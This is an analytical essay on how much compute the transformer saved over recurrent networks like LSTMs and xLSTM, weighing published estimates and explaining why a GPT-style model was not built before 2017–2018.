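xLSTM, which Maximilian Beck, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published in May 2024, also addresses the size of the memory. Its main type of layer is a linear transformer with gates added. It stores a matrix instead of a list of numbers, so a layer with vectors of 1,000 numbers could hold a million. Since the gates ignore the previous output too, training can process all the tokens in parallel. xLSTM also uses exponential input gates, which can exceed 1, so that important new information can outweigh what the memory already holds.

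Beck and colleagues added their changes one at a time. A plain deep LSTM failed almost completely, with a perplexity above 2,000. Residual connections and a wider, transformer-like block brought it down to 26, exponential gates to 18 and the matrix memory to 13.5, slightly better than the 14.3 of a transformer of similar size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also reports that a plain two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer LSTM at every size tested.

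In October 2025 the same group published a study of how xLSTM scales, using models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion training tokens. They found that xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer for the same compute, and that its advantage grew with longer contexts. The group invented xLSTM and has a company to promote it, and the largest transformers are far bigger than 7 billion parameters. Still, the results make it hard to argue that recurrence itself stops a language model from benefiting from scale.

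A fixed-size memory is still a disadvantage when a model must retrieve an exact detail from a long text, so some developers combine recurrent memory with attention. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, three out of every four layers use a recurrent matrix memory and the fourth uses ordinary attention.

Most of these changes were possible with the technology available in 2014. Parallel scans date from the 1980s and ran on GPUs by 2007. Schmidhuber described a matrix memory in 1991. Removing the previous output from the gates only simplifies an LSTM, and James Bradbury and three colleagues at Salesforce published a similar network in November 2016. A team in 2014 would still have needed its own substitutes for residual connections and layer normalisation, as it would have for a transformer.

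The hardware for a good recurrent GPT existed about as early as the hardware for a transformer, but the recurrent design was probably harder to discover. xLSTM's designers had years of experience with transformers, borrowed the transformer's block layout, and had a clear target to beat. A researcher in 2014 had no reason to make an LSTM's gates weaker to train it faster, or to connect a 1991 report to the problem.

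### Would progress have stopped without the transformer?

Gwern and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued about this online in 2021 as part of a wider disagreement over whether a single discovery can suddenly make a large amount of existing computing power useful.

Gwern held that it can, and that the transformer was an example. He said recurrent networks needed more than small changes to match transformers and could not make good use of the extra compute. Without transformers, he thought, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 and had it fail, and the field would then have kept using recurrent networks of fewer than 100 million parameters. He considered this an observed fact, since no recurrent network had kept up.

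Christiano replied that nobody can tell this from what happened, because it depends on what other researchers would have tried and whether they would have succeeded. Attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs by 2017, so he asked whether Gwern was imagining a world where nobody had invented it, or one where everyone used it for translation but never applied it to a single text. He thought Gwern might be right about some versions of the story, but that those versions were implausible.

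Gwern's figure of 100 million parameters is too low even for LSTMs that were actually built, since Google's 2016 LSTM had 151 million in its recurrent layers alone. His claim about how ordinary LSTMs scale is better supported, because Kaplan and colleagues had measured their scaling the year before. A much larger version of the 2016 network would very likely have fallen short of GPT-3.

But Christiano was right that this doesn't settle what would have happened. After 2017, most people who might have improved recurrent networks worked on transformers instead, so the lack of a recurrent rival by 2021 is weak evidence about a world without transformers. xLSTM gives his view some support, but not decisive support, since its inventors had transformers to learn from. Gwern had already made a similar point about other alternatives, which researchers had found by starting with a transformer and removing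 parts.

The most likely substitute in 2017 was an LSTM that could also attend to its own earlier states. Cheng and colleagues had built a small one in January 2016. Such a network still processes text in order, but its memory grows with the text, so it avoids the fixed-size memory that would have hurt a recurrent GPT-3 most. In 2019, the independent researcher Stephen Merity tried this approach as a piece of alternative history. His LSTM with a single attention head came close to the best transformers on a standard Wikipedia test after less than a day of training on one GPU.

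## How much compute did the transformer save, and did the saving depend on scale?

The LSTMs of 2015 and 2016 could have done part of GPT-1's job, but they needed more compute than a transformer to predict text equally well. Estimates range from about 7 times to several hundred times as much. Much of this range comes from disagreement over whether the transformer reduces compute by a constant factor or by one that grows with the size of the training run. Most experiments from 2012 to 2016 were small, so if the saving grows with scale, a researcher who compared the two designs on a single gaming card would have seen only a small part of it.

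### A gain that can change with scale

The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a transformer needs C FLOP to reach a given loss and an LSTM needs 10 times as much, the gain is 10. The gain is written as a function of compute, f(C), because it might not be 10 for a training run a thousand times larger.

That depends on how fast each network's loss falls as compute grows. For well-tuned networks, the loss usually follows a power law:

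LSTM loss = E + a / C^α

transformer loss = E + b / C^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponents α and β determine how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss above E plots as a straight line, and the exponent gives its slope.

Suppose the transformer has C FLOP, and call the compute that the LSTM needs to match it C′. The two losses are then equal, so a / C′^α = b / C^β. Solving for C′ gives (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α), and dividing by C gives the gain:

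f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the two slopes are equal, the last exponent is zero, so the gain is the same at every level of compute. If the transformer's slope is steeper, the gain grows with compute.

For example, take α = 0.06 and β = 0.08. The gain then grows with the cube root of compute, so a thousand times more compute makes the gain ten times larger. Suppose it starts at 6 for a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP:

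| Compute | LSTM loss above E | Transformer loss above E | Compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.79 | 3.40 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^18 | 2.50 | 1.96 | 6 × 10^19 | 60 |
| 10^21 | 1.65 | 1.13 | 6 × 10^23 | 600 |

These numbers are invented, but they resemble the pattern in the experiments described below. The gain rises a hundredfold, while the difference in loss at equal compute rises only from about 0.4 to about 0.5. Both curves flatten as compute grows, so closing the same gap in loss takes far more compute. Researchers usually compare two networks trained with similar resources, so they would see a gap that hardly changes.

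The gain also depends on whether C is the transformer's compute or the LSTM's. Here it is always the transformer's. In the second row, for example, the gain of 60 is the ratio of an LSTM run of 6 × 10^19 FLOP to a transformer run of 10^18 FLOP.

### Estimates from translation

In the best-known early figure, Hernandez and Brown calculated that the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than Google's 2014 LSTM ensemble to translate English into French equally well. They estimated that training the ensemble took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. Fully training the smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, but records of the run from Niki Parmar, one of the transformer's inventors, showed that it overtook the ensemble about 20% of the way through. Dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by a fifth of 3.3 × 10^18 gives 61.

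This 61-fold saving overstates what the transformer itself contributed. The 2014 system had neither attention nor subword tokens, so the figure includes three years of improvements. The ensemble's total was also estimated from machine time. Counting operations gives about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP for the five LSTMs, which would reduce the saving to about 17-fold. Vaswani and colleagues also estimated the transformer's compute from machine time, so the 61-fold figure is better understood as a saving in machine time, some of which came from GPUs spending less time idle.

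The saving was much smaller compared with a more recent model, Google's GNMT system of 2016, which was also recurrent but used attention and subword tokens. Hernandez and Brown estimated that GNMT took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to train. They found that the larger transformer matched it after 68% of a 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP training run, a roughly ninefold saving.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the training compute figures published by Vaswani and colleagues to estimate that the transformer was 20 to 50 times more compute-efficient. For the upper figure, they compared the larger transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks that used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. This comparison gives little evidence about the saving over LSTMs, and an ensemble takes more compute to train than a single model. Among single models, the larger transformer set a new record in English-to-French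 translation with less than a quarter of the previous best model's training compute.

### Estimates from the history of language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measured progress across the whole field instead of comparing two systems. They collected results for more than 400 language models on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They then fitted a scaling law of this form:

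loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

A model's effective parameters and effective data are its actual parameters and data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's publication date. If a 2020 model did better than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the difference counts in the fit as the result of better methods.

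Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months in their preferred fit, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold, though later papers sometimes date this figure from 2012. Ho and colleagues warned that their data did not directly show a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, and that newer methods might help small models much less than large ones.

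To isolate the transformer's effect, the fit included a term that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The best estimate was a 4.6% reduction, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). This 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

This method gave transformers and LSTMs the same slopes, so it could hardly have found a gain that depended strongly on scale. The estimated gain barely changed over a thousandfold increase in compute, from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. Ho and colleagues also tried letting the slopes vary. Those fits predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred fit, so the historical data could not establish whether the gain depended on scale. The newest methods and the largest training runs had mostly arrived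 together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that laboratories do not choose their training runs at random. Some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year, and publication dates do not capture that difference. If the laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes part of their success to the data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if better methods lead laboratories to use less data.

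In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year looked like 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in one of the second. He also noted that controlled experiments put the data exponent β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress about ninefold. A rate nine times lower would reduce the gain over the whole period from 22,000-fold to about threefold, which is hard to believe because direct experiments have found larger gains even in tiny models. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their data. Whitfill's more useful suggestion is to run experiments in which researchers control the methods and the compute.

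### Training LSTMs and transformers side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments with three kinds of network:

- A "modern" transformer, with the main refinements that researchers adopted after 2017.
- A "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 design. It uses the original sine and cosine waves for positions, an older function in its feed-forward layers, normalisation after each step instead of before it, and an older learning-rate schedule.
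- A plain one-layer LSTM, with settings based on a careful 2017 study of small LSTMs.

They trained all three on web text. The transformers ranged from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 to 11 million, so even the largest was much smaller than GPT-1. They searched for the best learning rate at several sizes, with equal effort for each kind of network, and used the trend to set the rate at the other sizes. They also turned off dropout in the LSTMs, after it had raised the loss of one small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5.

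They first measured individual refinements by changing one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time:

| Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each step | Normalisation before each step | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent | Adam | 1.67 |
| Sine and cosine waves for positions | Rotary positions, which rotate queries and keys | 1.44 |
| GeLU function in the feed-forward layers | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
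| Earlier learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying these individual gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it measured only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because its other parts suit a different engine. The test would therefore exaggerate how much the engine alone has improved.

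The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was larger, and it grew with scale. At a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 81), which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. The later refinements to the transformer somewhat reduced the compute needed to train it, but did little to change how fast its loss falls as compute grows, since the modern and retro transformers had nearly the same slope.

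Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate the gain for real models. At the compute of leading models in 2017, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 77-fold. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, the gain is 352-fold for an early transformer trained according to the advice of the time.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models and much less into more text, which turned out to be wasteful. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, and used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching to this rule cuts the compute needed by a further factor of between three and four. This saving also depends on scale, though not through a simple difference in slope.

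The total reconstructed gain is a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 72% of it, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88%. The remaining factor of about 2.7 matches the product of 1.33 from later refinements and a published estimate of up to 2 for mixtures of experts. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 725 instead of 352 for the transformer and 6,930 instead of 3,360 for the total, and people still quote these higher figures.

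Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the new total. The new total leaves out better training data and tokens, which could account for part of the difference, and Ho and colleagues may have overestimated. The two analyses disagree more about the transformer's share of all progress, which is a fifth in one and nearly three quarters in the other.

The two results are easier to reconcile if the slopes differ. Suppose nobody invents anything after the transformer, but the compute used in leading training runs grows 4.2-fold every year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. If the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the cube root of compute, the best models' advantage would still grow by about 60% a year. If we used a fit that allows only for steady improvement over time, we would mistake the effect of training transformers with more compute for new inventions.

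### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The evidence that the gain grows with scale is fairly good within the range of the experiments, but the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 1.16 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is 65,000 times larger. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, because matching an early transformer at that scale would take 352 times as much compute, or 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 60,000 times as much as Google used for its large LSTM language model in 2016.

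Over such a distance, a small error in the slope causes a large error in the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the fitted exponents, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho and colleagues' estimate as well as much lower ones.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Their LSTM had a single layer, and its training worked backwards through only 32 tokens at a time. Deeper recurrent networks with residual connections and better gates do far better than plain ones, as xLSTM showed. But Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so the test may have underestimated the transformer's advantage in using long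 contexts.

Other studies of slopes give only partial support. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) trained two kinds of recurrent language model on between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark. Although their architectures differed considerably, their losses fell with more data at almost exactly the same rate, with an exponent of 0.0656. A new architecture therefore does not necessarily change the slope, but because both networks were recurrent, the result does not show whether removing recurrence would.

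*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) compared LSTMs with transformers on speech rather than text. The two had the same irreducible loss, which supports Gundlach and colleagues' decision to subtract the same value of E, 1.9, from both curves. The transformer's loss fell more steeply with scale. Sanderson and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both cite the paper as evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient at small scales.

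Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments did not include LSTMs. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, and tested later modifications. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, so it nearly doubled the compute needed. In the larger model its gain was 0.96. They took this as a sign that sparse attention saves compute only at larger scales. But two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the larger model finished with a lower loss with sparse attention than without it (3.42 against 3.54), so by their definition the gain should be above 1.

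Economic models of AI often multiply compute by a number for the quality of the algorithms, which assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that this assumption is wrong. That is too strong for experiments with one plain LSTM and transformers of at most 29 million parameters. The experiments make it likely that the transformer's advantage over such an LSTM grew with scale, but the size of that advantage at 10^22 FLOP is still very uncertain.

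### Would the gain have shown up in a small experiment?

The experiments of 2012 to 2016 were much closer to the scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so estimating the advantage a transformer would have had in those years takes less extrapolation.

At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9. Dividing by 1.33 gives about 6 for the retro transformer. A transformer reaches that loss with roughly 10^15 FLOP. The other reference point is the gain of 77 in 2017. Going back six years from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, at a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, puts leading models in 2017 at about 2.4 × 10^18. Between the two points, compute rises about 2,400-fold and the gain about 13-fold, close to a cube root. This gives a rough formula for the early transformer:

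gain ≈ 6 × (C / 10^15)^(1/3)

| Size of the experiment | Compute | Estimated gain over a plain LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| One hour on a GTX 580 | 2 × 10^15 | 7 |
| One day on a GTX 580 | 4.5 × 10^16 | 20 |
| AlexNet's training run | 5 × 10^17 | 50 |
| One translation LSTM of 2014 | 2 × 10^18 | 80 |
| GPT-1 | 8 × 10^19 | 260 |

The first three rows are close to the range of the experiments, but the last is well outside it. Even the first row is uncertain. The gains of 7.9 and 1.33 come from fitted curves, while comparing individual training runs gives 5.9 and 2.7. By those figures, the early transformer was only about 2.2 times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scale. If the gain grew from there with the same slope, it would be about 8 after a day on a GTX 580, instead of 20.

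A researcher would probably have noticed even the smaller gains. In the invented example, where the gain at 10^15 FLOP was 6, the transformer's perplexity was about a third lower than that of an LSTM trained with the same compute. A gain of 2.2 would lower it by about 15%. By comparison, doubling the recurrent parameters of Google's LSTMs lowered perplexity by about 10%, and adding attention to a three-layer LSTM lowered it from 115 to 102 on the Penn Treebank. These gains are for models trained with the same number of operations. A transformer uses more of a GPU's capacity than a small LSTM does, so its lead would have been larger if both had trained for the same number of hours.

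The standard tests of the time might still have hidden the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues gave every network plenty of text for its size, but researchers in 2014 usually tested language models on the Penn Treebank, which has only about a million words. An efficient learner can soon memorise that much text, so regularisation such as dropout matters more than efficiency. A transformer that did much better on a large collection might have done no better on the Penn Treebank.

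Poor training settings could also have made an early transformer fail, for reasons that had little to do with attention. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain gradient descent and a batch size above 128. The Adam optimizer avoids much of this trouble, but it appeared only in December 2014.

The estimated saving also depends on which recurrent model the transformer is compared with. At about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, the formula gives a gain of about 150 over a plain LSTM, whereas Hernandez and Brown found a gain of 9 over GNMT. The comparison is loose, because GNMT translated single sentences, where a long memory is less useful. But GNMT already had attention and was a much stronger recurrent system than a one-layer LSTM. If the gain over a system like GNMT also grew with the cube root of compute, it would disappear below about 2 × 10^16 FLOP,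 or half a day of training on a GTX 580. By the same formula, the transformer would break even with a plain LSTM after about nine seconds of training on that card.

By 2016, then, a translation group could have run a quick test of self-attention against its best system and seen no benefit. In language modelling in 2013 or 2014, however, a working transformer trained for a day on a large body of text would have looked clearly better than the usual neural model, a recurrent network without attention.

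It would have been much harder to see how far the advantage would grow. Gundlach and colleagues point out that when a gain depends on scale, limited compute also makes it harder to discover, because the gain looks modest in small tests. A team in 2014 that measured a gain of 10 would have had a good reason to use transformers, but little reason to expect a gain in the hundreds from a much larger run. To find out, it would have had to train both networks at several sizes and compare how quickly each improved with scale.

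## Why did nobody build one sooner?

In early 2016 Google trained an LSTM language model with about 90% of the compute later used for GPT-1. Nearly every part of the transformer had been published by that summer, but GPT-1 did not come out until June 2018.

There are four main explanations. Researchers may have lacked the idea, lacked the computing power to search for it, seen no reason to want a large next-word predictor, or had hardware that favoured other designs. All four probably played some part, but they don't apply equally well to 2012 and 2016.

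### A missing idea

If people were held back because nobody had thought of the transformer, we would expect a long wait before it appeared and a short one afterwards. The dates fit this fairly well. The transformer came 33 months after attention, and GPT-1 came 12 months after the transformer.

Another Google team took most of that last step in January 2018. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that writes the opening of a Wikipedia article from web pages about its subject. The team included Łukasz Kaiser and Noam Shazeer, who had both worked on the transformer. They removed the encoder, which almost halved the number of parameters, and joined the source text and the article into one string with a separator between them. They trained the remaining decoder to predict every next token in that string. This is essentially GPT-1's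 architecture and pre-training task, and the GPT-1 paper cites Liu and colleagues for it.

Liu and colleagues removed the encoder so the model could handle long source pages, not to build a general-purpose language model. A transformer with an encoder stopped learning when it had to read 2,000 tokens of those pages. The decoder-only version kept improving up to 4,000 tokens, where it filled the 16 gigabytes of memory on each GPU. With further changes to save memory, they reached 11,000 tokens.

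The best transformer in "Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences" scored 38.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the real article on a scale from 0 to 100. An LSTM with attention scored 12.7, but it had only two layers of 128 units, so the comparison overstates the transformer's advantage.

By January 2018, a group at Google was using GPT-1's design for a single job. OpenAI's contribution was to use the network as a starting point for many tasks.

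The recipe did not depend on the transformer either. Also in January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder pre-trained an LSTM on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned it to classify documents. ELMo, another pre-trained LSTM, followed in February. Laboratories could have built both in 2016. If the lack of a better architecture had been the only obstacle, the LSTM versions would probably have appeared well before GPT-1, rather than in the same half-year.

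A missing idea therefore explains the delay better for the transformer than for GPT-1 as a whole. But several groups were trying to get rid of recurrence in 2016 and 2017, so the field probably didn't need one exceptional person to think of removing it.

### The cost of the search

A team that doesn't yet have the right design needs enough compute for the whole search, including the runs that fail.

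Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 methods used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each method, he added up the training runs reported in the paper that introduced it. The transformer paper's experiments used about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly half as much as OpenAI's single training run for GPT-1. Vaswani and colleagues ran them all on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. About half of the 36 methods needed less compute than GPT-2's training run.

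Judging by these figures, compute doesn't seem to have limited Google, which was already training a single translation model on 96 GPUs in 2016. Useful methods also came from outside rich companies. Only four of the 36 methods date from before 2018, and academic groups produced three of those, including subword tokens, which took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP.

But Barnett warns that his totals leave out unpublished failed experiments and the earlier work that each paper built on. Britz and colleagues used 250,000 GPU-hours to compare recurrent translation systems, which suggests how much compute a search can take. If their cards delivered 1.4 teraflop/s each, which is what a K40 achieves at 33% utilisation, that comes to about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, around 30 times the total for the transformer paper. On the other hand, Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully,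 so we would not know the minimum even if we knew the true total.

The time each experiment takes also matters, because researchers usually look at one result before choosing what to try next. Vaswani and colleagues needed 12 hours to train their base model. At the same utilisation, and ignoring limits on memory, other machines of the period compare like this:

| Machine | Time for one run | Runs in a year |
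|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580s (AlexNet, 2012) | 13 days | 27 |
| Eight K20s (translation LSTM, 2014) | 36 hours | 240 |
| Sixteen Titan Xs (Deep Speech 2, 2015) | 10 hours | 840 |
| Eight P100s (transformer, 2017) | 12 hours | 730 |

Slow experiments are a good explanation for why nobody built a transformer language model in 2012. A team with AlexNet's machine would have lost two weeks every time it chose a bad learning rate. They are a much weaker explanation for 2015, when the best-equipped laboratories could already test ideas as fast as the transformer's inventors did. However, fewer groups had such machines in 2015 than in 2017, so fewer people could try unlikely ideas.

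Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet and GPT-1 papers, gave a similar account in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people had good ideas but could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. AlexNet later needed only two GPUs. Sutskever estimated that the transformer took 8 to 64 GPUs of 2017, and he guessed that 64 of those would equal about two of today's. He concluded that research needs some compute, but not the largest amount anyone has.

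Sutskever has an interest in that conclusion, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised less money than its biggest rivals. Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it because it kept working with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. So convincing everybody else that the transformer mattered took many more GPUs than the eight that were enough to find it.

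### Who would have wanted one?

Most laboratories that could have built something like GPT-1 had other goals. Translation had users, public datasets and an agreed score, and researchers developed attention, GNMT and the transformer for it. Language models were often just one component of a speech recogniser or translation system. Researchers usually judged them by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text but not whether it helps with anything else. GLUE, a benchmark that combines nine language tasks into one score, appeared only in April 2018.

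Jozefowicz and colleagues are the clearest example. They trained Google's big LSTM in 2016, measured its perplexity, and stopped there. They could have fine-tuned it on a few other tasks without a new architecture or new hardware, but they had no strong reason to.

In April 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found that their LSTM had learned to track sentiment from unlabelled product reviews. According to the profile *Alec Radford*, this led Sutskever to think that a model trained on more varied text could capture many more structures of meaning. He imagined it eventually becoming a "learned core module" for superintelligence. When the transformer came out two months later, OpenAI already had a reason to build a language model with it, which most translation researchers did not.

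Lack of belief still can't fully explain the delay, because a few people held the belief much earlier. Sutskever had written about the promise of brute force in 2011, yet his best-known work of 2014 was on translation. Shazeer and colleagues wanted a trillion-parameter language model in January 2017. Scepticism was also fairly reasonable given the evidence at the time. In 2015, Dai and Le compared next-word prediction with an autoencoder and preferred the autoencoder.

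Belief also affects how people interpret a failed experiment. Sutskever told Patel that a correct idea can fail because of a bug, and the data alone won't show whether to keep debugging or give up. He relies on a "top-down belief" that something like the idea has to work. Someone who tried a transformer in 2015 with a poor learning-rate schedule would have faced this choice, and a translation researcher who already had a working LSTM would have had good reason to give up.

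The doubts continued after GPT-1. In 2019 the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that simple methods able to use more compute had repeatedly beaten systems into which researchers had built their own knowledge (summarised in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He evidently thought that many of his colleagues had not yet accepted this.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that the announcement of GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace". He described the idea that intelligence comes from making simple networks very large as unpopular and hard to prove in advance. Although he liked the idea, GPT-3 surprised him because he had expected the gains from scale to weaken by about 100 billion parameters. He probably understated the reaction, since the GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award that December at NeurIPS, a leading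 machine-learning conference. But if even GPT-3 left many researchers unimpressed, a GPT-1 in 2014 with an average score a few points above its rivals would not have convinced most of the field.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even when they are not better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Most of what researchers needed, including backpropagation (the method for working out how each parameter should change) and convolutional networks, existed by the end of the 1980s. But ordinary processors handled the necessary matrix multiplications badly, and attempts to build special machines for neural networks failed for lack of customers. The field had to wait until the 2000s, when researchers began to use graphics cards made for video games.

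The transformer replaced the LSTM after 2017 largely because it makes much better use of a GPU. The gap between them might have been much smaller on hardware that was good at long chains of small steps.

The transformer's good fit with GPUs doesn't explain so well why it appeared when it did. The GPUs of 2012 already suited transformers, so if a good fit were enough, somebody should have found the transformer soon after AlexNet. Hardware may have mattered more as a motive for replacing recurrent networks. Small recurrent networks trained fast enough that few people minded the wasted GPU capacity. But by 2016 Google was spreading its translation model, GNMT, over many GPUs and compromising on the model's design to keep them busy, so its engineers had a good reason to want a network without recurrence.

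Schmidhuber's 1991 network fits Hooker's account better. Its central operation was similar to the transformer's, but nobody could have demonstrated its value on the computers of 1991.

Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best recent evidence comes from capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Only researchers willing to spend years on slow experiments are likely to find out whether such a network is the better design.

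### A prize nobody knew about

dynomight's explanation combines belief and compute, and starts from a story about ancient Rome. The Romans never explored the Atlantic, because they had no reason to think there was anything in it. Suppose they had found a chest of gold in Carthage with a label saying that it came from an island somewhere out in the ocean. They might then have learned to build much better ships. dynomight thinks GPT-2 was like the island, in that computers could have reached it in 2005 if anyone had known it was there.

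The evidence that they could have reached it is the 41-day estimate for BlueGene/L, the nuclear-weapons supercomputer. That estimate assumes the machine ran at its November 2005 peak speed of 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

The figure of 10^21 FLOP for training GPT-2 is a compromise between four estimates. The lowest, 1.9 × 10^20, counts only one pass through the text, although OpenAI used several. Another, 8 × 10^20, is based on unsupported claims online about the chips OpenAI used. The two highest are both about 2.5 × 10^21. One comes from a published list of training runs, and the other from a model of the same size that DeepMind trained on more text. At full speed, training would take from 8 to 103 days, depending on the estimate.

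BlueGene/L would not have run at full speed, however. At a third of that speed, it would have needed four months to train GPT-2, and it may have been slower still. The machine had 65,536 nodes with half a gigabyte of memory each. Training GPT-2 takes at least 24 gigabytes, so one copy would have filled at least 48 nodes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on batches of 512 passages, so using every node would have meant splitting the work on each passage among 128 nodes that constantly exchanged results. If that had cut the machine to a tenth of full speed, training would have taken more than a year.

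The text would also have been hard to get outside a search company. None of this made GPT-2 impossible in 2005, and GPT-1 would have been far easier. By the same arithmetic, BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-1 in three and a half days at full speed, or in about ten days at a third of that speed. Cost was a bigger problem than time. Spread over five years, the machine's $290 million price works out to about $19 million for four months of use. No sensible funder would have paid that to find out whether next-word prediction did anything interesting.

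dynomight contrasts this with the American decision in 1961 to land on the moon. The planners knew the relevant physics and what it takes to keep people alive in space, and they were sure that success would be worth a great deal. They could therefore plan a route to a distant goal. Nobody working on language models in 2000 knew how to improve them much, how long that would take, what it would cost, or how good the result would be.

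People take small steps when they are that uncertain, so progress had to wait for the loop dynomight describes, in which experiments get cheaper, results improve and investment grows. GPT-1 came out of such a loop. OpenAI first trained an LSTM for a month on four GPUs and found one surprising unit in it, then trained GPT-1 for a month on eight GPUs. It built GPT-2 and GPT-3 only after GPT-1 had worked.

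Sutskever told Patel something similar about future AI. When a company releases something new, its rivals won't know how it works, but they will know that something different is possible, "and that is information".

dynomight's argument has one weakness that is hard to get around. We find it easy to imagine people in 2005 acting on the hint because we know that the hint is true. Researchers in every period hear many claims that some method will become powerful with enough resources, and most of those claims are wrong. A bare statement that 10^21 FLOP buys a good text generator would have been one more of them. The Romans in the story at least had a chest of gold.

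### Sending GPUs or papers back to 2008

Another thought experiment is meant to separate the effect of ideas from that of compute. Suppose researchers in 2008 could have received either a room full of modern GPUs or the papers on transformers and GPT, but not both. With which would they have built a GPT-style model sooner?

With the papers alone, a company or national laboratory in 2008 could have built GPT-1 within a year or two, though the engineering would have been painful. Nvidia's top gaming card that year, the GTX 280, had a peak speed of about 0.9 teraflop/s and 1 gigabyte of memory. At 33% utilisation, training GPT-1 in a month would have taken at least 100 of these cards, and each copy of the network would have had to be split across about three of them.

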